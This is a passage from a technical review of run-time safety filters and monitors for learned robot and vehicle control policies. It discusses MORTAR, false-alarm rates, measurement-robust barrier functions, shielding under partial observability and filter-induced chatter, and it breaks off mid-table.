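Success rose in 10 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in five. For the remaining case, ball balancing with TRPO, two tables in the paper give different success rates with MORTAR, 93% and 100%. According to the accompanying text, MORTAR had the best result on every task under the standard requirements, which fits only the higher figure.

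The share of failures that MORTAR prevented varied widely. With the TRPO policy for inserting a peg, failures fell from 8% to 2% of runs, while in strict ball balancing with PPO they fell only from 79% to 71%. The rates are averages over three random seeds, without error ranges. If each came from 100 runs, a rise from 82% to 86% could easily be due to chance. The 10 cases that changed in the same direction are better evidence together than any one of them alone. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, tested for comparison, often made performance worse, and cut the PPO policy's success at ball catching from 100% to 70%.

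MORTAR was also fast enough for a controller that issues 60 commands a second, which has 16.7 ms for each. It increased the average computing time per step from 7.5 ms to 8.8 ms, and even the slowest task averaged 10.5 ms. Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that does not use slopes, averaged 28.1 ms when allowed up to 100 iterations.

### What the tests leave out

In these tests, "safety" mostly means completing the task. The standard requirement is that the gripper eventually comes within 24 cm of the target in point reaching, and that the ball eventually comes within 10 cm of the tool in ball catching. An arm could meet the first requirement even if it hit other objects on the way. Only ball balancing has something like an ordinary safety requirement, because the ball has to stay within a set distance of the tray's centre. The results therefore show that MORTAR can make a policy more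 successful, but they are much weaker evidence that it can prevent collisions.

The tests also cover only one of the two causes of faulty actions that Wang and colleagues name. They added noise to the actions while collecting data, but tested the original policies without that noise and never added noise to the sensor readings. The predictor takes the same readings as the policy, so a wrong reading could cause errors in both.

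The predictors for the strict tests were trained on scores for the standard requirements. In ball balancing, the standard limit is 25 cm from the centre of the tray and the strict one is 10 cm. With distances in metres, a ball that strays 20 cm scores +0.05 under the standard requirement and −0.10 under the strict one, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 lets it pass. The two scores always differ by 0.15, so raising the threshold by that amount would have matched the monitor to the strict requirement. The mismatch between the training scores and the strict requirement may be one reason success rose only from 21% to 29%.

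Every new policy also needs a new predictor, even for the same task, because the labels depend on what the policy does after each action. At 60 steps a second, 5,000 runs take about seven hours of robot time. At the noisy policies' success rates, between about 1,000 and 2,900 of those runs would fail. These failures matter little in simulation, but with a real car many of them could be crashes. Developers would also have to repeat the data collection after every repair or update of the policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that a predictor based only on the physical system might avoid this.

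### False alarms and misses

A monitor can reject a safe action (a false alarm) or accept an unsafe one (a miss). On recordings set aside for testing, the predictors classified between 83% and 94% of steps correctly. This is only limited evidence that they would work well in normal use, where failures are much rarer than in the noisy recordings.

Suppose 1% of a policy's actions are unsafe and the monitor is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe actions. The results for 10,000 actions would be as follows.

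| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or one in twelve, are correct. At 60 actions a second, the monitor would raise about six false alarms every second and still miss ten unsafe actions in under three minutes. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to reject fewer than 1% of safe actions while still catching 90% of unsafe ones. This becomes harder as the policy improves. If only one action in 10,000 is unsafe, about one in 1,100 of the same monitor's alarms is correct.

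The reported accuracy is also not a measure of how well the predictor detects faulty actions, because every step in a run that ended badly counts as unsafe, even a harmless action early on. A predictor could score well by recognising runs that are already going wrong, without identifying the action that caused the trouble.

Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm that triggers emergency braking on a motorway is dangerous, while MORTAR usually changes an action only slightly. The tests give some evidence that these small changes are harmless. When a policy succeeds in every run by itself, any correction is unnecessary by MORTAR's own criterion. There were five such cases, and success stayed at 100% with MORTAR in four of them. The fifth is ball balancing with TRPO, for which the two tables give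 different figures. If 93% is the correct figure, unnecessary corrections caused failures in a task where the policy always succeeded by itself.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to correct an action only after several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would raise three successive false alarms only 0.1% of the time. But the state barely changes from one step to the next, so an error at one step is likely to recur at the next. Waiting also delays the correction. At 20 m/s, the car travels 4 m in two extra steps, which is enough for it to hit the obstacle instead of stopping in time.

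### Searching against an imperfect predictor

The predictor is more likely to accept an unsafe action when a program searches through many actions for one that passes. Suppose the predictor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If a search tries 20 unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With three tries, it is 14%. Because the search stops at the first accepted action, a single error can be enough for it to choose an unsafe one.

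*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and emphasises this problem. A low average error rate may be enough for choosing training data, because individual errors matter little there. But a monitor that controls what a robot does must not give wrong scores in any region that a search can reach. One way to test this is to search for unsafe inputs that the monitor accepts. Wan and colleagues report that robotics researchers have not yet done this for learned monitors.

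This concern applies to MORTAR because it searches with the basic iterative method, which is commonly used to find inputs on which a network is wrong. However, MORTAR keeps its search close to the recorded data by taking at most three small steps, staying within the usual range of actions, and targeting a score that is high but plausible. The added noise also means that the predictor has been trained on actions near those the policy would normally choose.

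The comparison with other search methods suggests that a search may sometimes exploit the predictor's errors. With PPO on the peg task, the policy alone succeeded in 82% of runs. Correction by Nelder–Mead lowered this to 74% with three iterations and 68% with 100. In strict point reaching with PPO, the longer search raised success from 68% to 75%. Over all 16 cases, success with Nelder–Mead was higher after the longer search in seven, lower in three and equal in six. A more thorough search therefore often finds better actions, but where the predictor is wrong, it can give worse results than the policy alone.

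### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Some monitors look for signs that a policy is in an unfamiliar situation, instead of predicting failure from labelled runs. FAIL-Detect, for example, learns only from successful runs, which are easier to collect. Another monitor, SAFE, learns to recognise failure from the policy's internal signals, so it does not work with a black-box policy.

Many of these methods set their threshold by conformal prediction. An engineer might record the highest unfamiliarity score in each of many successful runs and choose a threshold that 95% of these scores stay below. A new successful run then has about a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, if it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. This limits false alarms per run, which is more useful than a limit per step, but it doesn't limit how many failures the method misses.

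As Wan and colleagues point out, these scores measure whether behaviour is normal for the policy, not whether it succeeds. A policy that has never learned to brake for a certain kind of obstacle may drive towards it in its usual way, and an unusual but sensible evasive manoeuvre may set off an alarm.

Unfamiliar situations are also a problem for filters that learn a model of the world from recorded camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a small simulated car with two dangerous areas to avoid. The recordings never showed the car entering one of them, and the model predicted that if the car drove in there, it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

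One remedy is to train several predictors from different starting weights. They tend to disagree only where there was too little training data, so the filter treats strong disagreement like a predicted failure and avoids actions that lead to it. If the disagreement threshold is too low, the filter blocks ordinary actions, and if it is too high, the filter misses unfamiliar dangers.

But predictors that learned from the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement between predictors stayed low there, and the car collided with an obstacle. Their filter compares each prediction with the next observation. When the two differ, it evaluates the action against the most dangerous state in a range of possible states around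 the prediction. With this filter, the car steered away in time.

In the running example, a model that predicts the car will cover 2 m per step would be wrong by 1 m after a single step on such a surface. This error is a clear warning, but it appears only once the car is on the slippery area, so it helps only if the car still has enough room to react.

### Learned filters since MORTAR

No published method appears to build directly on MORTAR, but other researchers have addressed some of its weaknesses. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the predictive safety filter described earlier, which plans for a linear system by solving a quadratic program whose constraints come from the equations of motion. They keep the quadratic program but learn the constraints by reinforcement learning. The reward penalises violations and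 large changes to the proposed action, and includes a bonus for leaving safe actions unchanged.

The filter was tested on a simulated pole on a cart, with increasingly large errors added to the controller's commands. At the largest errors in the balancing task, the system broke its limits in 85.31% of steps without a filter and in 9.56% with an ordinary neural network as the filter. With the learned quadratic program, there were no violations in 100 episodes, which by the earlier formula is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% of episodes. The learned program also needed about 36 times fewer calculations per step than a conventional predictive filter.

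The conventional filter found no valid plan when the errors were largest. In another task with smaller errors, the system broke its limits in 68% of steps with this filter and 23% without a filter. The filter used a simplified linear model of the cart and looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The comparison therefore shows how badly a filter can perform with an unsuitable model, but not that learned filters beat conventional filters with a good model.

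Yin and colleagues also derive a mathematical test that can prove their filter safe, which MORTAR lacks. The test checks whether any proposed action, once filtered, could take the system from a state inside a chosen safe set to one outside it. If it finds no such case, a system that starts in the set stays there forever. However, the test requires the exact equations of a linear system, so the proof needs a model even though training and using the filter do not. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, but the fast version stops after a few iterations, such as ten.

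Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, aims to avoid needing a new predictor for each policy. It learns a model of the system and trains a filter in that model to avoid failures and states where the model is uncertain. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into an allowed and a forbidden region and replaces any forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. During training, the proposed actions come partly from the current policy with added noise and partly from noise alone, so that the filter learns to correct many policies.

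The method then trains a policy with the filter in place and uses the new recordings to improve the model. As the model's predictions become certain for more states, the filter allows more actions. In tests on a pole on a cart and a simulated two-legged walker, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. The pole had at most one failure in each of ten training runs.

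This caution reduced performance. A similar method without a filter earned higher rewards on both tasks. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR's performance stopped improving. According to the paper, the method does not yet explore such large systems efficiently. The failures were counted during training, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the filter would prevent failures by a finished policy.

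MORTAR and these two filters need a short list of state variables, while many newer robot policies work from camera images and written instructions. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a method for correcting the actions of such policies without retraining them. According to the paper, most existing corrections of this kind are limited because they check only the immediate action. These policies usually output a short sequence of actions at once, so the method uses the whole sequence to estimate the robot's path and detect whether an obstacle blocks it. It then corrects the action with a barrier function. This function requires the obstacle's position, and if the robot's estimate of that position is wrong, the corrected action can be faulty too.

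## Correcting actions when the measurements are wrong

A monitor that uses the same faulty sensor as the policy can approve the same faulty action. Suppose the car is 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, but the sensor reports 44 m. The policy holds its speed, and a Simplex monitor allows the action because it predicts a gap of 42 m after the next step. The true gap after that step is 39 m, which is too short for the car to stop.

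### States that produce the same readings

If the sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m, true gaps of 41 m and 47 m can both produce a reading of 44 m. Holding speed is faulty at 41 m but harmless at 47 m. A monitor that has only this reading must either accept the action in both cases and risk missing a fault, or reject it in both and sometimes intervene needlessly. A better algorithm or a larger network doesn't change this, because the input is the same in both cases.

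*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states this limit as a formal proposition for filters that work from a neural network's summary of camera images. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) makes the more general point that a sensor limits how well and how safely a robot can perform a given task, regardless of the robot's policy or computing power.

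In an experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

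In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a filter had to prevent spills. The researchers compared a filter that used only a camera with one that also used a touch sensor, and set their thresholds so that each would let through about 12% of spills. When the bottle was full, each filter let the arm pour in 14% of trials. When it was empty, the camera-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours, while the filter with the touch sensor blocked 40%.

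### Adding information

A second sensor can distinguish states that produce the same reading on the first, as long as the two don't fail together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 approaches. If their misses are independent, both miss it once in a million approaches. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from heavy rain that blinds both, they both miss it about once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times as often.

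A sensor that is available only during training helps less. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax filter that used only the ordinary camera at run time, but whose model had to predict infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The filter had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not measure the wax's temperature.

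Sometimes the software discards information about a danger that the sensor recorded. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball that a planner steers through a maze with a randomly placed block. Motion sensors provide the ball's position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera images. A filter brakes the ball if the proposed action seems likely to cause contact. They built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is dangerous in one and safe in the other.

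They compared filters that read three different networks, with each filter's threshold set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Network that the filter reads | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangers due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The planner's own, also trained on danger labels | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
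| A separate one, trained only on danger labels | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

*Results of Mootz and colleagues. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact.*

While learning to predict how the scene would change, the planner's network had lost information about the block. All three filters met the 2% target for the average miss rate, but the filter that read this network accepted 15% of block-related dangers. An average miss rate can therefore look good even if the filter can barely detect one kind of danger. The separate network recovered the lost information, but no network could recover something the camera had not recorded. The results come from a single simulated maze, and the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions rather than on the planner's.

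### What an error margin costs

If engineers know the largest possible measurement error, the monitor can require an action to be safe in every state that fits the reading. For the car with an error of up to 3 m, this gives the limit found earlier, so the policy may hold its speed only at readings of 45 m or more. That distance includes 40 m to stop, 2 m for the step and 3 m for the error. With a perfect sensor, the limit would be 42 m.

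If the policy holds its speed for as long as the monitor allows, the result depends on the actual error.

| Actual error | True gap when full braking begins | Distance to the obstacle after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 3 m too long | 40 to 42 m | 0 to 2 m |
| None | 43 to 45 m | 3 to 5 m |
| Reads 3 m too short | 46 to 48 m | 6 to 8 m |

When the sensor is accurate, the margin makes the car brake 3 m, or 0.15 seconds, earlier than necessary. This hardly matters on an open road, but the margin doesn't shrink as the car slows down. Even at walking pace, the monitor would stop the car about 3 m from a wall, so the car could never park next to it. In a narrow space, a margin can rule out every position. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side. If the measurement of its sideways position can be wrong by more than that, no position in the lane is certain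 to be safe.

Errors in measured speed can require a larger safety margin than errors in measured distance. If the speed reading of 20 m/s can also be wrong by 1 m/s, the monitor has to allow for 21 m/s, at which the car needs 44.1 m to stop and covers 2.1 m per step. The lowest distance reading at which the car may hold its speed then rises from 45 m to 49.2 m.

The margin also protects only against errors within the assumed bound. If the sensor overstates the gap by 5 m, the car begins to brake at a true gap of 38 to 40 m and can hit the obstacle at up to 4.5 m/s. Random noise may have no strict bound. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) instead gives a lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe for a given time.

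### Combining readings over time

A monitor that stores earlier readings can often use a smaller margin. A reading of 50 m means the true gap is between 47 and 53 m. After one step at 20 m/s, it is between 45 and 51 m. Suppose the next reading is 44 m, which by itself would mean a gap of 41 to 47 m. Only gaps of 45 to 47 m fit both readings, so the car may hold its speed for another step, although the second reading alone would have required braking. Storing earlier readings doesn't help against a constant bias, as is also true for a policy with memory.

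Shields for partly observed systems extend this idea to whole sequences of actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the shield keeps track of every state that fits the past actions and readings. It allows an action only if, whatever the next reading is, the system can still avoid every bad state using the readings alone. Computing the shield requires a list of the possible transitions and readings, but not their probabilities.

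In another experiment, a learning policy received the set of possible states but had no shield. It still chose unsafe actions, sometimes even after training. The set describes where the system may be now, but the policy still has to work out where each action could lead.

This kind of shield becomes too cautious if a sensor can occasionally mistake any state for any other, because then no reading rules out any state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) therefore use probabilities in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They use labelled examples to estimate a range for how often the perception software gives each output in each true state. Their shield calculates which beliefs about the state are consistent with these ranges and the history. It allows an action only if the action has at least a chosen probability of being safe under every such belief.

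For example, suppose a camera reports a blocked road as clear in 1% to 3% of cases and a clear road as clear in 95% to 99%. Before looking, the car puts the chance of a blocked road at 10%. After a report of "clear", this chance is at most

0.1 × 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.35%.

A shield that requires 99% certainty lets the car drive on, but Carr and colleagues' shield would not, because the road could still be blocked.

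The method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. If they do, every allowed action meets the stated safety bound over a limited number of steps. The guarantee assumes a finite number of states, known laws of motion, and errors that depend only on the current state. The last assumption is doubtful for cameras, because software that misses an obstacle due to its unusual colour will probably miss it in the next image too, yet the calculation treats the second "clear" as independent evidence. Computing time also limits the method. The version with a guarantee worked on the smaller test problems but not the largest, and a faster version that samples possible beliefs has no such guarantee.

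*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a related shield that doesn't need a precise model of the perception errors. The paper warns that a shield can lead a system into states where the shield allows no action, even with perfect perception.

### Barrier functions with room for error

An ordinary control barrier function assumes that the controller knows the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term for measurement error. If ŝ is the estimated state and ε the largest possible error, the condition becomes

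ḣ(ŝ, a) − ε (A + B |a|) ≥ −α h(ŝ).

The constants A and B bound how much the parts of the condition can change when the state changes, with B covering the part that depends on the action. A stronger command needs a larger margin because its effect may differ more from the expected one if the estimate is wrong. As ε approaches zero, the condition becomes the ordinary one.

At a gap of 44 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with α at 1 per second, the ordinary filter required the car to brake at 4 m/s². If only the distance can be wrong, by up to 3 m, then h could be as low as 1 m instead of 4 m. A is then 1 per second and B is zero, and the filter that allows for this error requires braking at 4.75 m/s².

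Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured angle, the Segway left the safe range under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed within it under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the angle. The largest error in that run was 0.201, so the safety guarantee, which assumed errors of at most 0.2, did not strictly cover it.

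For some systems, no action satisfies the robust condition once the error is large enough. Engineers often add a penalty term so that the software always returns an action, but that action may violate the condition. The constants also make the filter more restrictive than necessary, because they describe the steepest change anywhere. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) avoids this by enforcing the ordinary condition over the exact set of possible states.

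### When the possible states require opposite actions

Even an exact check fails if different possible states need opposite corrections. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a system whose state x must stay between −1 and 1 and drifts away from zero by itself. Suppose the estimate is zero but can be wrong by 0.8. The paper's barrier condition requires a push of at least 0.575 in the negative direction if x is really 0.8 and in the positive direction if x is −0.8, so no single push satisfies the condition in both cases.

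A filter can steer a system into such a region by choosing actions that are valid at the time. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a filter that chose a valid action whenever one existed, and this still happened from several starting points. They propose adding further barriers to keep the system where a push affects safety in the same direction in every possible state. In their simulation, the system had to stay outside an oval region, and the extra barrier confined it to one side of the oval. The proof covers systems with a single control input of unlimited strength, so it doesn't apply directly to a car, whose brakes have limited force.

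Robots face the same conflict when they can't tell whether an obstacle is slightly to the left or slightly to the right. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports that filters that require one action to be safe in all possible states tend to make the robot hesitate in front of the obstacle. Filters that add a margin to a single estimate keep the robot moving, but it collides more often as the estimation error grows.

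Their compromise takes the worst case only for the part of the barrier condition that doesn't depend on the action, and evaluates the effect of the action at the estimated state. This doesn't guarantee safety in every case, but a quick calculation can often show afterwards that the chosen action was safe. They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, then adjusted it in simulation to interfere less.

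| Filter | Collisions, small errors | Collisions, large errors | Runs out of time, large errors | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Barrier with an adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe in all possible states | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, learned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

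*Results of Rober and colleagues for a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle, from 1,000 runs per filter and error level. "Small" and "large" are error settings of 0.1 and 0.3.*

Rober and colleagues then tested the learned filter on a four-legged robot that walked past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had covered by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary barrier filter and in none with the learned filter. If the filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten, so the simulations are the stronger evidence. The learned filter has no formal guarantee, and it needs a bound on the error, which the researchers set to cover both the drift and the added error.

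### Repairing the observation

All these filters change the action, but a filter can instead change the reading before it reaches the policy. If the car's sensor can be wrong by 3 m, software can subtract 3 m from every reading. A policy that brakes at 42 m then brakes when the sensor reads 45 m, which gives the same protection as the error margin without overriding any action. This works with a black-box policy because it requires access only to the inputs.

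Other methods try to recover the correct readings. *LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) uses rules in signal temporal logic, for example that a quantity must stay within a range or must not change abruptly. It finds the nearest series of readings that satisfies the rules, and uses that series to guide a generative model that reconstructs the data. In tests on traffic, air quality and drone data, this reduced errors in forecasts from attacked or faulty sensors, but An and colleagues did not test it with a controller.

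The choice of rules would be critical for a controller. A rule that the gap can't jump from 44 m to 52 m in one step helps to remove a bad reading because it describes what is physically possible. But a rule that the gap always stays above 2 m describes what should happen. If the true gap were 1 m, a repair that enforced this rule would raise the reading to 2 m and hide the danger.

### Two filters for drones with degraded positioning

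Zongo and Wei compared changing the action with changing the observation in their simulated delivery drones, which must stay at least 100 m apart. The policy had trained with accurate positions. Its three actions are to slow down by about 2.6 m/s, hold speed, or speed up by the same amount. In the tests, an imaginary opponent shifted the reported positions and speeds to hide danger as well as possible. The errors could be at most 60R metres in each position coordinate and 2R metres per second in speed, where R is the severity described earlier.

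Both filters begin by estimating the most dangerous traffic that fits the readings. The filters have no access to R, so the designers choose an assumed severity, such as 0.7. The software then shifts the estimated positions of each pair of drones towards each other by 42 m per drone in each coordinate, and adjusts their estimated speeds by 1.4 m/s so that they approach each other as fast as possible. It treats two drones that appear to be 200 m apart on a straight east–west route as 116 m apart.

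The action filter uses this estimate in a barrier function designed by hand,

h = |r|² − 100² + w (r · v),

where r is the relative position, v the relative velocity, and w a weight in seconds. The last term is negative when the drones are approaching each other. The filter predicts h one second ahead for each of the three actions, and accepts those that leave at least 80% of its current value. It then picks the accepted action closest to the policy's choice.

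Suppose the two drones in the example appear to fly one behind the other at the same speed, and w is 5 seconds. In the worst case, the gap is 116 m and shrinks by 2.8 m/s, so h is about 1,830. If the rear drone holds its speed, h falls to about 1,230, or 67% of its current value, so the filter makes the drone slow down.

The observation filter gives the policy the same worst-case estimate, as if it were the true reading, and the drone carries out whatever action the policy chooses. In the example, the policy receives a gap of 116 m and a closing speed of 2.8 m/s.

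The researchers ran 100 episodes for each setting, with about 65 drones per episode. The action filter barely changed the number of near collisions at any assumed severity. The observation filter reduced them by about 90% on average.

| Severity R | Near collisions per episode, no filter | Near collisions per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate positions) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
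| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.02 |

*Results of Zongo and Wei with an assumed severity of 0.7 and w at 5 seconds. The average appears to include severities not shown here.*

The average smallest distance between drones also rose, from 250 m to 375 m. When positions were accurate, however, the observation filter increased near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode (from two to eight in 100 episodes). Chance may explain part of this increase, but near collisions also rose when the filter assumed a severity of 1, which suggests that the filter caused some of them. The policy responds to dangers that don't exist, and in dense traffic an unnecessary change of speed can create a new conflict. An assumed severity of 0.1 gave little protection once the actual severity reached 0.25.

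Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier function accounts for only the distance and closing speed over the next second. The policy has learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of speed changes, and an override in the middle of such a sequence can spoil it. The observation filter leaves these sequences intact and starts them earlier. Giving more weight to closing speed made the action filter intervene in harmless encounters and also made it less safe. At a weight of 20 seconds, it did worse than no filter. The observation filter worked about equally well at every weight tested.

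This explanation is plausible, but the action filter rarely intervened at assumed severities up to 0.7, so it may have failed in those tests simply because it did too little. When the assumed severity was 1 and the positions were nearly accurate, it overrode almost every decision and still didn't improve safety.

The action filter in this comparison was also weakly designed. It could choose among only three actions, its barrier function was made by hand, and the policy was trained without it. Its prediction included the drone's own change of speed but not those of the other drones. Zongo and Wei note that barrier functions learned together with a policy have done well elsewhere, so their result is not evidence against action filters in general. They did not test other kinds of run-time filter or a policy trained to withstand position errors.

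They also point out that an action filter can come with a proof that the system stays safe, while the observation filter has no guarantee of its own. The proof would have been of little use in these tests, because near collisions continued even though some action almost always met the barrier condition. Perhaps the other drones did not behave as the one-second prediction assumed.

Both filters depend on a correct bound for the position error and on accurate headings. A heading error could make a drone approaching head-on appear to be crossing, and neither filter allows for this. The observation filter also needs a policy that responds well to the danger in the corrected observation. If a car's policy has never learned to brake for a certain kind of obstacle, subtracting 3 m from the distance will not make it brake. Correcting the observation can therefore fix faults that begin in the sensor,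 but faults from training still require changing the action.

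## What repeated correction does to the controller and its task

When a filter replaces an action, the policy has to continue from a state that its own action would not have produced. Training may never have included such a state, and the policy may output the rejected action again at the next step. The machine can therefore stay safe but do its task badly or not at all. Training the policy together with the filter can prevent some of this, but the policy may then depend on the filter.

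### Overrides that lead to unfamiliar states

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured how overrides affected a robot arm that sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The arm's policy had learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but any policy can go wrong outside the states it trained on.

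The robot completed the task in 43% of trials with a barrier filter, which pushed the arm away from the person's hand. The detours often took the arm to positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover. The researchers' own filter slows or stops the arm along the path that the policy has planned. The robot completed 80% of trials with this filter and 77% with no filter, but with no filter it broke the safety rule in every trial. The researchers also withheld speed measurements from the policy so that slowing down would not produce unfamiliar observations.

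Stopping on the planned path works here because the person's hand soon moves away. If an obstacle stayed put, the arm could remain stopped forever. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### A policy that keeps pushing against a limit

Suppose a new rule limits the car to 20 m/s on an empty road. The policy was trained before the rule existed and always proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². A Simplex monitor brakes fully for one step whenever the proposed action would take the car above the limit, then returns control to the policy. Starting at 20 m/s, the car's speed at successive steps is 19.5, 19.7, 19.9, 19.4, 19.6, 19.8 and 20.0 m/s, and the cycle then repeats. The car stays within the limit, but it brakes fully almost three times a second.

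A barrier filter for the same limit allows an acceleration of at most α(20 − v). The speed v rises smoothly towards 20 m/s, and near that speed the filter replaces the controller's 2 m/s² with almost zero at every step.

| Filter | Steps overridden | Average correction | Acceleration at the limit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 2 in 7 | 2 m/s² | Alternates between +2 and −5 m/s² | 19.7 m/s |
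| Barrier | All | 2 m/s² | Almost zero | Almost 20 m/s |

The Simplex monitor overrides far fewer actions but gives a much worse ride. The average correction is the same because the car's acceleration has to average zero at the limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which policies that did not account for their filter caused this kind of chatter.

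Phan and colleagues prevent it on their rover by using different distances for taking control from the policy and returning it. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. The policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Braking alone would not create that distance, so after stopping, the fallback turns the rover in a random safe direction and drives it until there is enough room.

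Without a fallback manoeuvre, a machine can get stuck. Suppose a filter stops the car in front of a permanent obstacle and the policy still proposes accelerating. The state no longer changes, so a policy without memory or randomness proposes the same action at every step. The filter rejects it every time, so the car obeys the safety rules but never reaches its destination. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to when and how a fallback should take over than to the other parts of a filter.

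### What a policy learns from corrected actions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists three ways to combine a filter with training. If engineers add the filter only after training, the policy may never learn to act safely by itself. If the filter also corrects actions during training, exploration is safer, but the policy may come to rely on the corrections. Engineers can also penalise the policy for overrides or small safety margins, so that it learns to propose safe actions.

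What the policy learns from an override depends on which action the training software records. Suppose the policy proposes holding speed at a gap of 40 m and the filter brakes fully instead. If the software records "hold speed" with the safe outcome, it credits a dangerous action with the result of braking. If it records "brake fully", the example is correct, but the data don't show that holding speed is dangerous. Penalizing "hold speed" adds this information without requiring a crash.

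Phan and colleagues compared two of these approaches on a simulated pendulum, using two training algorithms. In one, the fallback replaced every unrecoverable action, and the policy trained only on the replacement. In the other, the policy trained on its own unrecoverable action with a large penalty. The fallback then ended the attempt safely, but the policy did not train on the fallback's actions.

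After a million training steps, the researchers tested each policy from the same 1,000 starting states and stopped a test at the first unrecoverable proposal. The policies trained on replacements made such a proposal in all 1,000 tests, on average after about 15 of a possible 500 steps, while the penalised policies made none. Policies trained with random recoverable actions as replacements, instead of the fallback's actions, also made an unrecoverable proposal in every test. Chance variation in the tests can't explain so large a difference, but the two approaches differed in both the penalty and the use of replacements as examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either.

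### Policies that depend on the filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied the question on a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study changes or removes one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The researchers trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds per setting, and tested the finished policies with and without a filter. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 m of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached.

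| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps overridden, filter on | Total steps, filter on | Steps in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
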